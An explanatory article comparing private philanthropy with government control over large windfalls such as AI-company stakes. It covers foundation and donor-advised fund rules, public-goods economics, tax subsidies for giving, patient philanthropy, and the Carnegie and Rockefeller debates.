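# Private philanthropy or government: who should allocate windfall wealth

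## What is being compared

Windfall wealth is a large, sudden gain that far exceeds what its owners or a government had planned for. Oil revenue is the usual example, and the rise in an AI company's shares is a recent one. Allocation means deciding which purposes and people receive money, as distinct from earning it or handing it out. The owners of a windfall can allocate it themselves, through philanthropy, or a government can take a share and allocate that. The argument over which is better goes back at least to the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, whose 1889 essay "The Gospel of Wealth" urged the rich to give their fortunes away before they died.

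By late 2026 the United States had considered three proposals that made this choice concrete, each involving 5% of a company's shares or of a billionaire's wealth. In July Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. In October Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company, which makes the Claude models, would commit 5% of its shares to its own fund if stockholders approved. Kaplow's *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats* (2026) reported that in November Californians voted down a one-time 5% tax on most of billionaires' wealth, including company shares. A similar share of an AI fortune could therefore go to a public fund, a company's fund or a state treasury, and different people would decide how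 to use it in each case.

### How large the sums are

The value of a 5% stake changes with the share price. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) valued the 5% stake in Anthropic at around $100 billion, based on the $2 trillion valuation that investors hoped for before the company's stock market debut. A month later, KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which makes the same stake worth $75 billion.

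Giving USA estimates that Americans gave $617.20 billion to charity in 2025 (*Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*, 2026). Living individuals gave $394.2 billion, foundations $117.15 billion and corporations $43.67 billion, and bequests provided $62.19 billion. The federal government spent about $7 trillion in its 2025 fiscal year, about eleven times total charitable giving, and state and local governments spent trillions more. A $75 billion block of shares equals nearly two thirds of what US foundations give in a year, or about four days of federal spending. If the holder kept the block and paid out 5% a year, the $3.75 billion would cover less than five hours of federal spending.

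The block looks much bigger next to single institutions. The Gates Foundation had an endowment of roughly $77 billion at the end of 2024. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds a 26% stake in the company. That stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to AFP. Sums like these can't replace much of what governments do, but they can easily dominate a field where governments spend little.

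### How money moves when the owner decides

A private foundation is a charity that gets its money from one donor or family. The donor gives it shares, deducts the gift from taxable income up to an annual limit, and never pays capital gains tax on the rise in the shares' value. The foundation makes grants, selling shares as it needs cash. Its board decides where the grants go, and the donor usually picks the board and often sits on it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the state attorney general can act against self-dealing and misuse, but nobody outside the foundation can overrule the board for choosing a foolish or unpopular purpose, as long as it is legally charitable.

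US law requires a foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year. Grants and reasonable running costs both count, and the IRS charges a 30% tax on any shortfall. The foundation must also file a public return every year that lists its grants, assets and top salaries. A foundation and its insiders may generally hold no more than 20% of a business's voting stock between them, so a foundation is a poor way for a founder to keep control of a company. These rules don't force a foundation to close, and it can last forever if its investments grow faster than it spends.

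Donors who want less paperwork and more privacy can open a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity such as Fidelity Charitable. They hand over the shares, take the whole tax benefit at once, and recommend grants whenever they like. The charity legally has the final say, but it rarely refuses a recommendation if the recipient is itself a qualifying charity. It publishes the grants it makes but need not reveal whose account each one came from. No rule requires an account to ever pay out. National Philanthropic Trust, which surveys these charities, puts the combined payout of all accounts above 20% a year, though that average could include many accounts that pay nothing. A foundation can even meet its 5% payout requirement with a grant to a donor-advised fund, which has no deadline for paying it out.

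These accounts have another advantage for founders whose companies have not yet gone public. Founders can generally deduct the full market value of shares they give to such an account, but if they give the same shares to their own foundation, they can deduct only what they originally paid, which may be close to zero.

A philanthropic LLC (limited liability company) is an ordinary company that its owner uses for giving. Moving shares into it earns no deduction, because the owner has not yet given anything away; the deduction comes when the LLC donates to a charity. In return, the owner can make grants, invest in businesses, pay people directly and, unless the owner has promised not to, fund political campaigns. The law does not set a minimum payout or require the kind of public return that a foundation files. Anthropic chose this form for its fund, citing the flexibility. The drawback, as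 Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told AFP, is that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary", although Anthropic has said it will report on what the fund does. Willison (2026) had noticed a similar gap in the parent company some months earlier. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit, and unlike a nonprofit, such a business does not have to file public documents with the IRS every year.

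The people who could stop a company-owned LLC are the company's directors and the stockholders who elect and remove them. At Anthropic, a separate trust also selects a growing share of the board. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the main accountability mechanisms in corporate law all push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. An ordinary stockholder who objected to a grant would probably complain that it cost too much. Of these groups, only the trust might have a strong reason to ask whether the grant went to the right people.

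### How money moves when a government decides

The most familiar public route is through taxes and the budget. A legislature passes a tax, or voters do so themselves in states that allow ballot measures, and a tax agency collects it. The money normally goes into a general fund, from which the legislature allocates sums for government departments to spend on staff, contracts, benefits and grants. Either house of Congress, the president or the courts can block a tax or spending decision, and voters can respond at the next election. In November 2026, California's voters rejected the billionaire tax and passed a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

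Government budgets, audits and contracts are mostly public, and citizens can request many of the other records. Individual tax returns and parts of the security budget stay secret. The money Congress gives departments usually expires, often after a single year, so officials feel pressure to spend it, whereas a foundation's board may feel pressure to preserve its money. Social Security and similar benefits are paid under standing law, without an annual vote.

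Tax revenue is pooled, so nobody can say what a particular tax dollar bought. The federal government ran a deficit of about $1.8 trillion in 2025, and extra revenue might only reduce borrowing. A legislature can tie a tax to a purpose such as health care, but it can also cut its existing spending on that purpose, leaving the total almost unchanged.

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often built from resource revenue, that separates receiving a windfall from spending it. The fund can take in government revenue or shares handed over by companies. OpenAI's reported plan would rely on donated equity rather than taxes, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Professional managers invest the money under a mandate from the legislature or finance ministry, and a withdrawal rule limits how much can go into the budget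 each year. Norway's rule limits annual withdrawals to about 3% of the fund's value, averaged over time. A legislature can usually change a withdrawal rule it wrote, unless a constitution prevents it. Politicians allocate the withdrawn money as they would any tax revenue. Norway's fund publishes every company it owns a stake in, while several Gulf states reveal little about their funds.

With a cash dividend, the government decides who qualifies and how much each person gets, and the recipients decide how to spend the money. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from its oil fund every year since 1982. The size of the payment is public, the legislature can raise or cut it, and households don't have to account for what they buy. A 5% stake in one AI company would support only a small dividend if it were shared among all Americans. A $75 billion fund that paid out 4% a year would have $3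 billion to share among roughly 340 million people, or just under $9 each. A dividend large enough for people to notice would require a far larger stake or far fewer recipients.

### Four meanings of "better"

The claim that donors choose better or worse than governments could mean several things. The first is benefit per dollar, which is how many lives the spending saves, or how many years of schooling or dollars of income it produces, regardless of who asked for it. The second is how well the spending matches what the public wants. The third is legitimacy, which is whether the people deciding have a right to decide and whether those affected get a fair say. An elected legislature can legitimately fund something that most voters dislike. The fourth is the ability to notice and correct mistakes, which requires somebody to measure results, a reason to publish the bad ones and the power to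 change course.

A programme can do very well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a donor spends $10 million on mosquito nets in a poor country and saves one life for every $5,000. Few public programmes in the United States could come close to saving 2,000 lives with that money. But Americans send most of their own donations elsewhere. International affairs received $33.02 billion of the giving that Giving USA counted for 2025, about 5%, while religion received $151.58 billion, about a quarter. (Giving is a crude gauge of public opinion, since a rich donor's preferences weigh more.) An equal cash payment to every American household, by contrast, might be popular, and an elected legislature would have voted for it, but much of the money would reach people who hardly need it.

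Priya Shanker's essay on AI fortunes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review shows how easily arguments about legitimacy and results get mixed. Her main example is Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million effort to reform the public schools of Newark, New Jersey, which she says arrived with a largely predetermined agenda. She thinks it should have begun by listening to residents and put part of the money into parent organising and local governance. She also admits that nobody can know whether pupils would have learned more that way. Her objection is therefore about legitimacy, and better test scores would not answer it. But Shanker also says her case is practical as well as moral, because good programmes falter when communities feel shut out. That claim about results may well be true, but Newark can't support it, because the outcome of her alternative is unknowable.

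Neither side is obviously better at correcting mistakes. The owner of an LLC can close a failing programme in an afternoon, and outsiders may never learn that it failed. A government auditor can publish a damning report on a public programme, but the programme can run for another ten years because the contractors and recipients who depend on it lobby to keep it.

### Compared with what

Any claim about a programme's effect depends on what would have happened to the same money, or the same people, if someone else had chosen. Researchers can't observe this counterfactual, so they estimate it. A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places that got a programme with the change in places that did not.

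Take an invented case. A donor opens clinics in one county just after year 5, and a neighbouring county gets none. These are the infant deaths per 1,000 births:

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| County with clinics | 62 | 50 | 35 |
| County without clinics | 53 | 48 | 40 |

Between year 5 and year 10, deaths per 1,000 births fell by 15 in the clinic county and by 8 in the neighboring county, which had no clinics. The difference-in-differences estimate is the first change minus the second, so the clinics prevented an estimated 15 − 8 = 7 deaths per 1,000 births. The donor's annual report might give only the fall of 15, which would overstate the clinics' effect.

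The subtraction is valid only if deaths in the two counties would have changed by the same amount without the clinics, and the figures for year 0 suggest they wouldn't have. Between year 0 and year 5, before any clinic opened, deaths fell by 12 in one county and by 5 in the other, already a difference of 7. Whatever caused the faster fall in the first county (rising wages, perhaps, or cleaner water) seems to have continued at the same pace, and the clinics may have had no effect. Careful studies therefore look at several years of data from before a programme starts, though parallel trends in those years don't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel without the programme.

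Suppose, though, that the clinics really did prevent 7 deaths per 1,000 births. The donor's money then did better than no programme, but the question is whether it did better than the government would have done with it. If the county would have taxed the same money and spent it on water pipes that prevented 10 deaths per 1,000 births, leaving the choice to the donor led to 3 more deaths per 1,000. Or the county may have planned clinics of its own and dropped them when the donor turned up. Economists call this crowding out, where one source of funding falls because another has stepped in. The donor's real contribution is then whatever the county did with the money it saved. The owner might also have given nothing if left untaxed, in which case the alternative to a tax was a larger private fortune and no clinics. A study of one programme can rarely tell these cases apart, because it seldom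 observes what another chooser would have done with the same money.

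## Economic models of who should choose

Economists also use models to work out who would choose better under stated assumptions. Most of these models concern public goods, which many people can enjoy at once and nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as clean air or the end of a disease. Markets supply too little of these goods because people can benefit without paying, which economists call free riding.

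### How much of a public good is enough

Paul Samuelson gave the standard answer in 1954. Add up what each person would pay for one more unit of the good, and keep supplying units until that sum falls to the cost of the next one. For n people,

MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MC

where MRS (the marginal rate of substitution) is the money a person would give up for one more unit and MC is what that unit costs. Suppose three neighbours would pay $50, $30 and $20 for a streetlamp that costs $90. None of them would buy it alone, but together they value it at $100, so they should have it. If a second lamp is worth only $70 to them, they should stop at one.

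The condition doesn't settle who should hold a windfall, because the right amount of a public good can depend on who is rich. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, works through a household of two, Claude and Dorothy, in which Claude cares more about the shared good. They should spend about half of their joint wealth on it if Dorothy has nearly all the private spending money, and about two thirds if Claude does. Similarly, a founder with $50 billion might offer $1 billion for research on a disease when a poor patient could offer only $100. Moving the founder's money to someone else changes the total that people would offer, and therefore the "right" amount of research.

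Bergstrom (1993) points out in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* that the simple rule also assumes a tax costs the economy nothing beyond the money collected. If raising $1 in tax costs the economy $1.30 because people work or invest less, a tax-funded project has to be worth at least $1.30 per dollar spent.

### Why majorities leave gaps

Governments don't add up valuations in this way. In *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy*, Weisbrod (1972; final version 1975) asked what happens when they follow a vote instead. He imagined seven voters who each pay the same tax per unit of a public good but want different amounts of it. Under majority rule, the middle voter gets exactly the amount he wants. Three voters pay for more than they want, and the other three get less than they would willingly pay for. A tax that charged each person what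 the good was worth to him would fix this, but people would understate its value to lower their bills.

The three who want more can move to another town or form a smaller government of their own. They can also buy a private substitute, such as a guard dog in place of more police, though it will do little for the neighbours. Or they can set up a charity. Weisbrod's theory is that many charities exist to supply public goods that the median voter won't pay for. It predicts that charities will do more where people's wants differ more, and that they will often fund a service before government does. He noted that private donors in sixteenth-century England paid for schools, hospitals, bridges and fire-fighting equipment when the state did little outside the military. He offered this only as slight evidence, and it fits other explanations too.

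Weisbrod's theory does not fit billionaires well. It describes charities that pool money from many people who want more of the same thing, but one very rich donor can decide alone which gap to fill, or can fund something nobody else wants.

### One windfall and three projects

Take an invented town of 100 households with a windfall of $250,000, enough for a bus line, a school extension or a clinic for a rare disease. These are the benefits to each household, in dollars:

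| | Bus line | School | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 commuter households | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 35 families with children | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 25 households with a sick member | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| **Total for the town** | **355,000** | **320,000** | **610,000** |

If the town votes on the projects in pairs, the bus line beats the school 65 to 35 and the clinic 75 to 25. But the clinic would bring by far the largest total benefit. A rich donor whose brother had the disease would build the clinic, so in this example the donor makes the best choice.

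Now suppose a nearby hospital starts treating the disease, and the clinic's value to each affected household drops from $20,000 to $6,000. The clinic's total value falls to $260,000, and the bus line becomes the best choice. The majority votes for the bus line as before, and this time it is right. The donor, still thinking of his brother, builds the clinic, which gives the town $95,000 less benefit than the bus line would have.

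Neither chooser reacted to the number that changed. A vote counts how many people prefer something and ignores how strongly they prefer it. The donor acted on his own attachment, which happened to match the largest need in one case and missed it in the other. A donor who loved schools would have done worse than the voters both times. Whether rich people's attachments tend to fall on neglected needs is a question for surveys, and no model can answer it. (Two common defences of philanthropy, that donors try risky ideas and that many donors serve more purposes than one government, don't arise here, since the town has one donor and knows every benefit in advance.)

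The sick households could in principle buy the result they need. In the first case they gain $450,000 from getting the clinic instead of the bus, while everyone else loses $195,000, so they could compensate the others and still be better off. Weisbrod assumes that such deals mostly fail, because people bargain strategically, information is hard to get and the law forbids selling votes.

### Control for whoever cares most

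A government and a private body often want the same project, and the question is then which of them should control it. Besley and Ghatak, in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001), illustrate their answer with a school. A government agency can improve the school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the agency and 5 to a charity that cares a great deal about the children. The charity has cash but can't make the improvement itself. No contract can specify the investment or the school's quality, so the two sides bargain over money only after the agency has decided whether to invest.

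Suppose the agency owns the school. Once it has invested, it will finish the job even if the charity pays nothing, because finishing is worth 1 to it. The charity therefore has no reason to pay, since it gets its 5 anyway. The agency expects this and doesn't invest, because it would spend 2 to gain 1.

Suppose instead that the charity owns the school. If the two can't agree, the charity can't finish without the agency, and both get nothing. They bargain over a joint gain of 6 and take 3 each. The agency gains 1 after its cost of 2, so it invests.

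The general version needs four symbols. Let θg and θn be the value that the government and the charity place on each unit of benefit, b the benefit if they cooperate, and B the benefit if they fall out, which depends on who the owner is. After an even split, the government receives

½ [(θg + θn) b + (θg − θn) B]

before its costs. With θg = 1, θn = 5 and b = 1, this gives 3 when the charity owns the school (B = 0) and 1 when the agency does (B = 1). When the charity cares more, the second term is negative, so the government gains less from investing if its work would be useful even without a deal. Charity ownership weakens that effect. Besley and Ghatak conclude that control should go to whichever side values the project more, even if the other side does all the investing.

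The result depends on several assumptions and can fail without them. One is that the charity can't hand the school back once the agency has invested. If it could, it would do so and collect 5 instead of 3, and the agency would again refuse to invest. Another is that the two sides have equal bargaining power. *Incomplete contracts and optimal ownership of public goods* (Schmitz, 2012) shows that if the government has a share π of the bargaining power, it should own the project when (1 − π)θg is greater than πθn. If the government's valuation is 1 and the charity's is 5, that happens when π is below one sixth. A government that weak can expect almost nothing from a bargain, so it invests more as an owner, when it can count on the benefit of its own work.

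Each side must also know how much the other cares about the project. *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods under Asymmetric Information* (Schmitz, 2021) assumes this information is private, so some negotiations fail and the non-owner's work is wasted. Skill at investing then matters again, and if both sides expect to value the project equally, the one with lower costs should own it. Müller and Schmitz find a similar exception when entering negotiations is costly, which can make government ownership best even when the charity cares more.

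In the exception that matters most for windfalls, Besley and Ghatak find that the side that cares more about a project may no longer be the better owner if the owner sets the design and the two sides disagree enough about it. For example, a church and a ministry may both want a good school but disagree about religious teaching. Besley and Ghatak also warn that the best deal for the two bargainers may be a poor one for society, since an overzealous charity can push for too much of its favourite cause.

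The model is about who should run a project that both sides want, but a founder and a legislature would usually spend a windfall on different things. A founder who cares intensely about pandemics therefore can't simply cite this result as a reason to keep the money. The model better supports partnerships such as the Tanzanian district hospitals that Besley and Ghatak describe, which churches manage with government money and staff.

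### When public and private money replace each other

In one special case, it makes no difference whether the donor or the government chooses. Suppose a founder has $100 million, gives $10 million to malaria research and keeps $90 million. The government then taxes her $4 million and spends it on the same research. If she cuts her gift to $6 million, she still has $90 million and the research still gets $10 million. She preferred that outcome before the tax, so she makes the cut, and the tax crowds out an equal amount of giving.

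Peter Warr published a version of this neutrality result in 1983. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proved more generally that a small redistribution of wealth among people who contribute to a public good leaves its total unchanged. A larger one can change the total. If the government taxed the founder $15 million for malaria research, she could cut her $10 million gift only to zero, and the research would gain $5 million.

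Subsidies can cancel out in the same way. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (University of Pisa, 2017) models a government that uses the same tax revenue to subsidize gifts and to fund the good directly. With a 30% subsidy, an extra dollar of giving costs the donor only 70 cents, but the government then has 30 cents less to spend on the good. Total spending on the good therefore rises by only the 70 cents the donor paid, as it would have without the subsidy.

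Real donors and governments often break these conditions. Many donors enjoy the act of giving, which economists call warm glow. A government grant is a poor substitute for that enjoyment, so these donors cut their gifts by less than the tax. Taxing people who gave nothing can't displace any gifts from them. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors don't know one another's circumstances, a dollar of public money can displace less than, exactly, or more than a dollar of giving. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* finds that neutrality also fails when contributors take into account their own effect on prices.

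With windfalls, the most common failure is that the government spends the tax on something other than the owner's cause. If it taxes the malaria donor $4 million and uses the money to repair roads, she can't restore the old outcome by cutting her gift. Who allocates a windfall therefore matters most when the owner and the government want different things.

### How much of a founder's gift is public money

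Taxpayers share the cost of most large gifts, and the size of their share depends on what the founder would otherwise have done. Suppose a founder in the top tax bracket gives away $100 of listed shares that cost her almost nothing. If she had sold them, she would have owed $23.80 in federal tax, from the 20% capital gains tax and a 3.8% tax on investment income. Giving them away avoids that tax and also lets her deduct their full $100 value from her other income.

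From 2026 that deduction saves her at most $35, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025). The top income tax rate is still 37%, but Fredrikson's *Giving With Limits* explains that the new law trims top earners' deductions by 2/37, which reduces the saving on each dollar from 37 cents to 35. The law also disallows the deduction for each year's gifts up to 0.5% of the donor's income, a trivial amount for a gift of this kind. The Treasury therefore gives up $23.80 + $35 = $58.80. The founder would have kept $76.20 from a sale, so after her $35 saving the gift costs her $41.20. Taxpayers pay for more than half of the gift but have no say in where it goes.

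The answer changes if she would never have sold her shares. Many founders hold their shares until death and borrow against them when they need cash. Their heirs can then treat the market value at death as their purchase cost, so nobody pays capital gains tax on the earlier gain. The estate may still owe a 40% estate tax on the shares, unless careful planning avoids it.

| What the founder would have done without the gift | Federal revenue forgone per $100 |
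|---|---|
| Sold the shares and spent the money | $23.80 + $35 = $58.80 |
| Held them until death and left an estate that paid the 40% tax | $35 + $40 − $14 = $61 |
| Held them until death and avoided estate tax | $35 |
| The same, with a gift that dwarfs her income | about $0.40 |

The $14 in the second row is estate tax on the $35 that the founder saved and left to her heirs. The row does not account for growth or the delay before the government would have collected the tax.

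The last row comes from the annual limits on deductions. Donors can deduct gifts of appreciated shares worth up to 20% of their income if the shares go to a private foundation, or 30% if they go to a public charity or donor-advised fund, and can carry any excess forward for five years (DTS Foundation, *Understanding the AGI Deduction Limits*, 2022). A founder who earns $10 million a year and gives her foundation $1 billion in shares can deduct $2 million a year for six years. That saves her $4.2 million, or 42 cents per $100 given. If she would otherwise have sold the shares, the government forgoes about $24 per $100 in total, including the capital gains tax. For the very largest gifts, the avoided capital gains tax usually matters much more than the deduction, but it is a loss to the public only if the donor would have sold the shares.

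Going public can also increase a founder's tax deduction for giving shares to her own foundation. Once the shares are quoted on an established securities market, she can deduct their full value instead of only what she paid, according to ThinkAdvisor's *May an individual take a deduction for charitable contributions to private foundations* (2024).

Weisbrod's theory can justify these subsidies. His fourth voter would welcome more of the public good if someone else paid part of the cost, so a majority could sensibly vote to subsidise donors. But he argued that the subsidy should depend on how much a gift benefits other people. The tax code doesn't make this distinction, so a dollar for malaria research and a dollar for a private school's rowing club can earn the same deduction.

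### The case for giving later

The economist Philip Trammell argues that a patient donor should often invest their money and give it away much later. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) starts from the fact that donors and other funders can differ in pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less simply because it comes later. A government with a 2% rate values saving a life 35 years from now half as much as saving one today, while a patient donor values the two equally.

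Investors are impatient too, and their impatience pushes up the return on savings. The essay *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* gives an example in which investments return 7% a year and 2 points of that reflect investors' impatience, so the cost of producing a given amount of welfare rises by only about 5% a year. A donor who doesn't share that impatience gains a little every year she waits, and after a century her money would buy roughly 6.6 times as much good as it would today.

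How fast she should spend depends on the risks. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* gives a formula, which it credits to Frank Ramsey's work of 1928 and to Trammell, for the share of a fund to spend each year:

(rη − r + δ) / η

Here r is the investment return, and δ is the donor's discount rate, which for a patient donor is mainly the yearly chance that the money will be lost or become useless. η measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. When η is 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, r cancels out, and the donor should spend a fraction δ of the fund each year. A donor who puts the yearly risk at 0.5% would then spend 0.5%, and one who puts it at 5% would spend 5%, roughly the legal minimum for American foundations. If η is 2 and the return is 5%, the first donor would spend 2.75%.

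The formula treats the donor as the only funder. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) adds an impatient funder, which could be a government. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything early on and the patient donor pays for everything later. This gives the impatient funder an advantage, because it can spend freely now and leave the later years to the donor. Even so, a small patient donor can do far better by waiting than by spending at the others' pace, so a law that forces foundations to pay out faster could make the outcome much worse by her standards.

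The case for waiting is sensitive to small risks. A future government might seize the fund, or later trustees might spend it on things the donor would have hated. In the 7% example, a combined risk of just under 2% a year would wipe out the whole gain from waiting. The world could also change in ways that make the money useless. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* mentions both human extinction and a future so rich that there is little left for philanthropy to do. A founder who expects AI to cause either soon has a strong reason to spend now.

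A further objection, which Galle raises in *Pay It Forward* (2016), is that American foundations and similar bodies hold about $1 trillion and spend only a tiny part of it each year while urgent needs go unmet. In *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (2021), he adds that the investments grow tax-free, so the subsidy is worth more the longer the money sits, and that the taxpayers who fund it may never see the benefit. A patient donor could reply that people in the future count as much as people now. That answers the charge of neglect, but today's taxpayers still fund the subsidy.

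Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, asks why the donor should be the one to invest the money. The donor could give $10 billion to poor people now, and they could put it in an index fund themselves if they wanted their descendants to have it. If they would rather spend it, the donor overrules them by waiting. The donor's best defence is that people may care too little about their own future or their descendants, but a donor who argues this is claiming to know their interests better than they do.

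Governments can also be patient. Norway limits withdrawals from its sovereign wealth fund to 3% a year, which is the rate the formula gives when η is 1 and δ is 3%.

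## Whether private donors have the right to choose

Economic models mostly assume that whoever holds the money may spend it. Political philosophers ask whether a rich donor has the right to make public decisions at all, even good ones. Carnegie gave the classic defence of the donor.

### Carnegie's rich trustee

Carnegie begins *The Gospel of Wealth* by claiming that great fortunes are inevitable and good for humanity. He argues that large-scale industry makes goods cheap, that few people have the talent to run it, and that those few will always earn more than they can sensibly spend on themselves. He quickly dismisses the alternatives, writing that humanity has already tried communism and that all progress came from abandoning it. The only question he leaves open is what the rich should do with their surplus.

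The rich can leave their fortunes to their families, leave them to the public in their wills, or give them away while they live. Carnegie thinks large inheritances usually harm the heirs. He is almost as critical of bequests to the public, because he thinks other people often thwart a dead man's wishes and a man deserves no thanks for leaving what he couldn't take with him. He also thinks spending a fortune well takes as much ability as making it, so the man who made it should give it away himself.

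Carnegie welcomed heavy estate taxes. Pennsylvania already took a tenth of most estates, and he wanted rates that started at nothing for modest sums and rose until the state took at least half of a millionaire's estate. He expected the tax to push rich men to give their money away while they were alive, which he thought would do far more good than anything done with it after they died. He thought the living donor had the best claim to a great fortune, followed by the state and then the heirs.

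The donor's claim to choose rests on his judgement. Carnegie says the rich man should treat his surplus as a trust fund and act as "agent and trustee for his poorer brethren", bringing them his superior wisdom and experience. His main example is the Cooper Institute, a free college in New York founded by the industrialist Peter Cooper. Carnegie argues that Cooper's workers would have wasted much of the money if he had paid it to them as higher wages. He also guesses that $950 of every $1,000 given to charity is badly spent. If he was right, most donors of his day were choosing badly, which is a problem for an argument that relies on donors' judgement.

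The weakest step is the one from making money to choosing public purposes. A man who runs a steel company well has shown that he can control costs and pick managers. He hasn't shown that he knows whether a town needs a library more than a sewer. The comparison with a trustee is also loose. Somebody else normally appoints a legal trustee and sets the terms, and the beneficiaries can sue. Carnegie's trustee appoints himself, writes his own terms and answers only to public opinion, which Carnegie trusted to be right most of the time. If the public judges so well, it is not obvious why it shouldn't choose the purposes too. (Carnegie could reply that people can recognise a bad gift without being able to plan a good one.)

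### Rockefeller asks Congress for a charter

John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, gave Congress the chance to decide how much control the public should have over such a trustee. In 1910 his advisers asked for a federal charter for a foundation that could work on almost anything, anywhere. *Democracy & Philanthropy* (Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski, 2013) recounts the episode, but the foundation published the book, so its remarks on Rockefeller's sincerity need some caution. He had set aside Standard Oil shares worth about $50 million, though rumour put the figure at $1 billion, more than the entire federal budget of $694 million.

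The bill reached the Senate at a bad time. A week later, the Justice Department filed its Supreme Court brief calling for the break-up of Standard Oil. Some opponents feared that every charity funded by the foundation's oil shares would protest whenever the government took the company to court. Others noticed that the charter covered all "elements of human progress", which the trustees might stretch to include defending monopolies. The Springfield Republican, a Massachusetts newspaper, warned that whoever controlled the money could dictate to the nation's charities. Senator Weldon Heyburn of Idaho, the bill's most stubborn opponent, thought the whole thing was a scheme to perpetuate Standard Oil.

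Some criticism came from people who generally approved of philanthropy. Edward Devine, a prominent figure in social work, wanted the government to have a say in choosing trustees, a rule that the foundation spend its income each year, and a limit on how long it could exist. Rockefeller's lawyer, Starr Murphy, replied that public officials on the board would face pressure from constituents to make particular grants. He also pointed out that Congress would receive annual reports and could amend or repeal the charter at any time.

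In 1911 Rockefeller's side went much further and offered these controls:

- The foundation could hold no more than about $100 million.
- It had to spend all its income.
- It had to spend its principal after 50 years, or after 100 if Congress and two thirds of the directors agreed.
- A majority of nine outsiders could veto any new trustee. The nine were the US president, the chief justice, the president of the Senate, the Speaker of the House, and the presidents of Harvard, Yale, Columbia, Johns Hopkins and the University of Chicago.

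The veto gave voters only limited power, because five of the nine people who shared it ran private universities and could outvote the four federal officials. Rockefeller had endowed one of those universities. Even so, the package was far stricter than current federal law, which sets no maximum size, closing date or outside veto for foundations.

Congress still didn't pass the bill. Attorney General George Wickersham told President Taft that a small group with that much money and such vague purposes might be "in the highest degree corrupt in its influence". He also thought it absurd for Congress to perpetuate a fortune in Rockefeller's name while the government was asking the courts to break up his company. Taft agreed, and the concessions didn't change Heyburn's mind. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up in May 1911, but the hostility continued. The House passed a bill by 152 votes to 65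 in January 1913, and a Senate committee backed it by 10 to 4, but the session ended before the full Senate voted. Distrust of Rockefeller himself seems to have mattered at least as much as any principle about foundations.

Murphy had expected from the start that New York would grant a charter easily, and it did in May 1913. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Charter* (1913) let it hold property "without limitation as to amount or value" unless the state legislature later imposed limits, and let the trustees spend as they judged best. The charter included none of the concessions Murphy had offered Congress, so the opponents who held out there had lost those controls without stopping the foundation. Rockefeller gave the foundation $100 million in its first year and $82.8 million in 1919, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913*, so it soon outgrew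 the limit he had been willing to accept.

### The Walsh Commission

A federal inquiry, the Commission on Industrial Relations, soon reopened the question. Taft had created it in 1912, but it did most of its work under President Woodrow Wilson. Wilson chose Frank Walsh, a Kansas City lawyer who had left school at ten, as its chairman (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2014).

In April 1914 Colorado militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking coal miners at Ludlow, and about twenty people died, including eleven children. The Rockefellers controlled the largest mining company in the strike. Later that year the Rockefeller Foundation hired William Lyon Mackenzie King, a future Canadian prime minister, to study industrial relations, and he also advised the family on its labor troubles in Colorado. Critics who had warned in 1910 that the foundation would serve the family's business could now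 cite a real case.

Walsh opened hearings on foundations in New York in January 1915. The newspaper report *Would Hit the Size of Foundations* listed the Rockefeller, Carnegie, Sage, Cleveland and Baron de Hirsch foundations as under investigation. The first witness, Samuel Untermyer, who had been counsel to a congressional inquiry into Wall Street's "money trust", wanted to limit the size of foundations. Basil Manly, the commission's research director, later recommended that large foundations with broad purposes be required to have a federal charter, with a limit on their funds, government inspection and full public reports. He also wanted the government to spend more on education and social services, to counter the foundations' influence.

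Only Walsh and the commission's labour members signed Manly's recommendations, and Congress enacted none of them. Until 1969, Congress did not require foundations to pay out a minimum amount each year.

### Power that nobody can vote out

Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, revived the old complaint in *Just Giving* (2018). A summary of the book from Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, describes big philanthropy as power that is "largely unaccountable, often perpetual, and lavishly tax-advantaged". A company that makes bad products loses customers, and a politician who makes bad decisions can lose an election. A foundation has neither customers nor voters, and its grantees are unlikely to criticise it because it pays them. It can also outlive its founders. Taxpayers cover part of the cost of many gifts.

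Reich makes two arguments for foundations, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), and doesn't conclude that they should close. The pluralism argument is that foundations weaken "government orthodoxy" by letting more people define and pay for public goods. The discovery argument is that foundations can try risky, long-term ideas that companies will avoid because they need profits soon and elected officials will avoid because they need votes.

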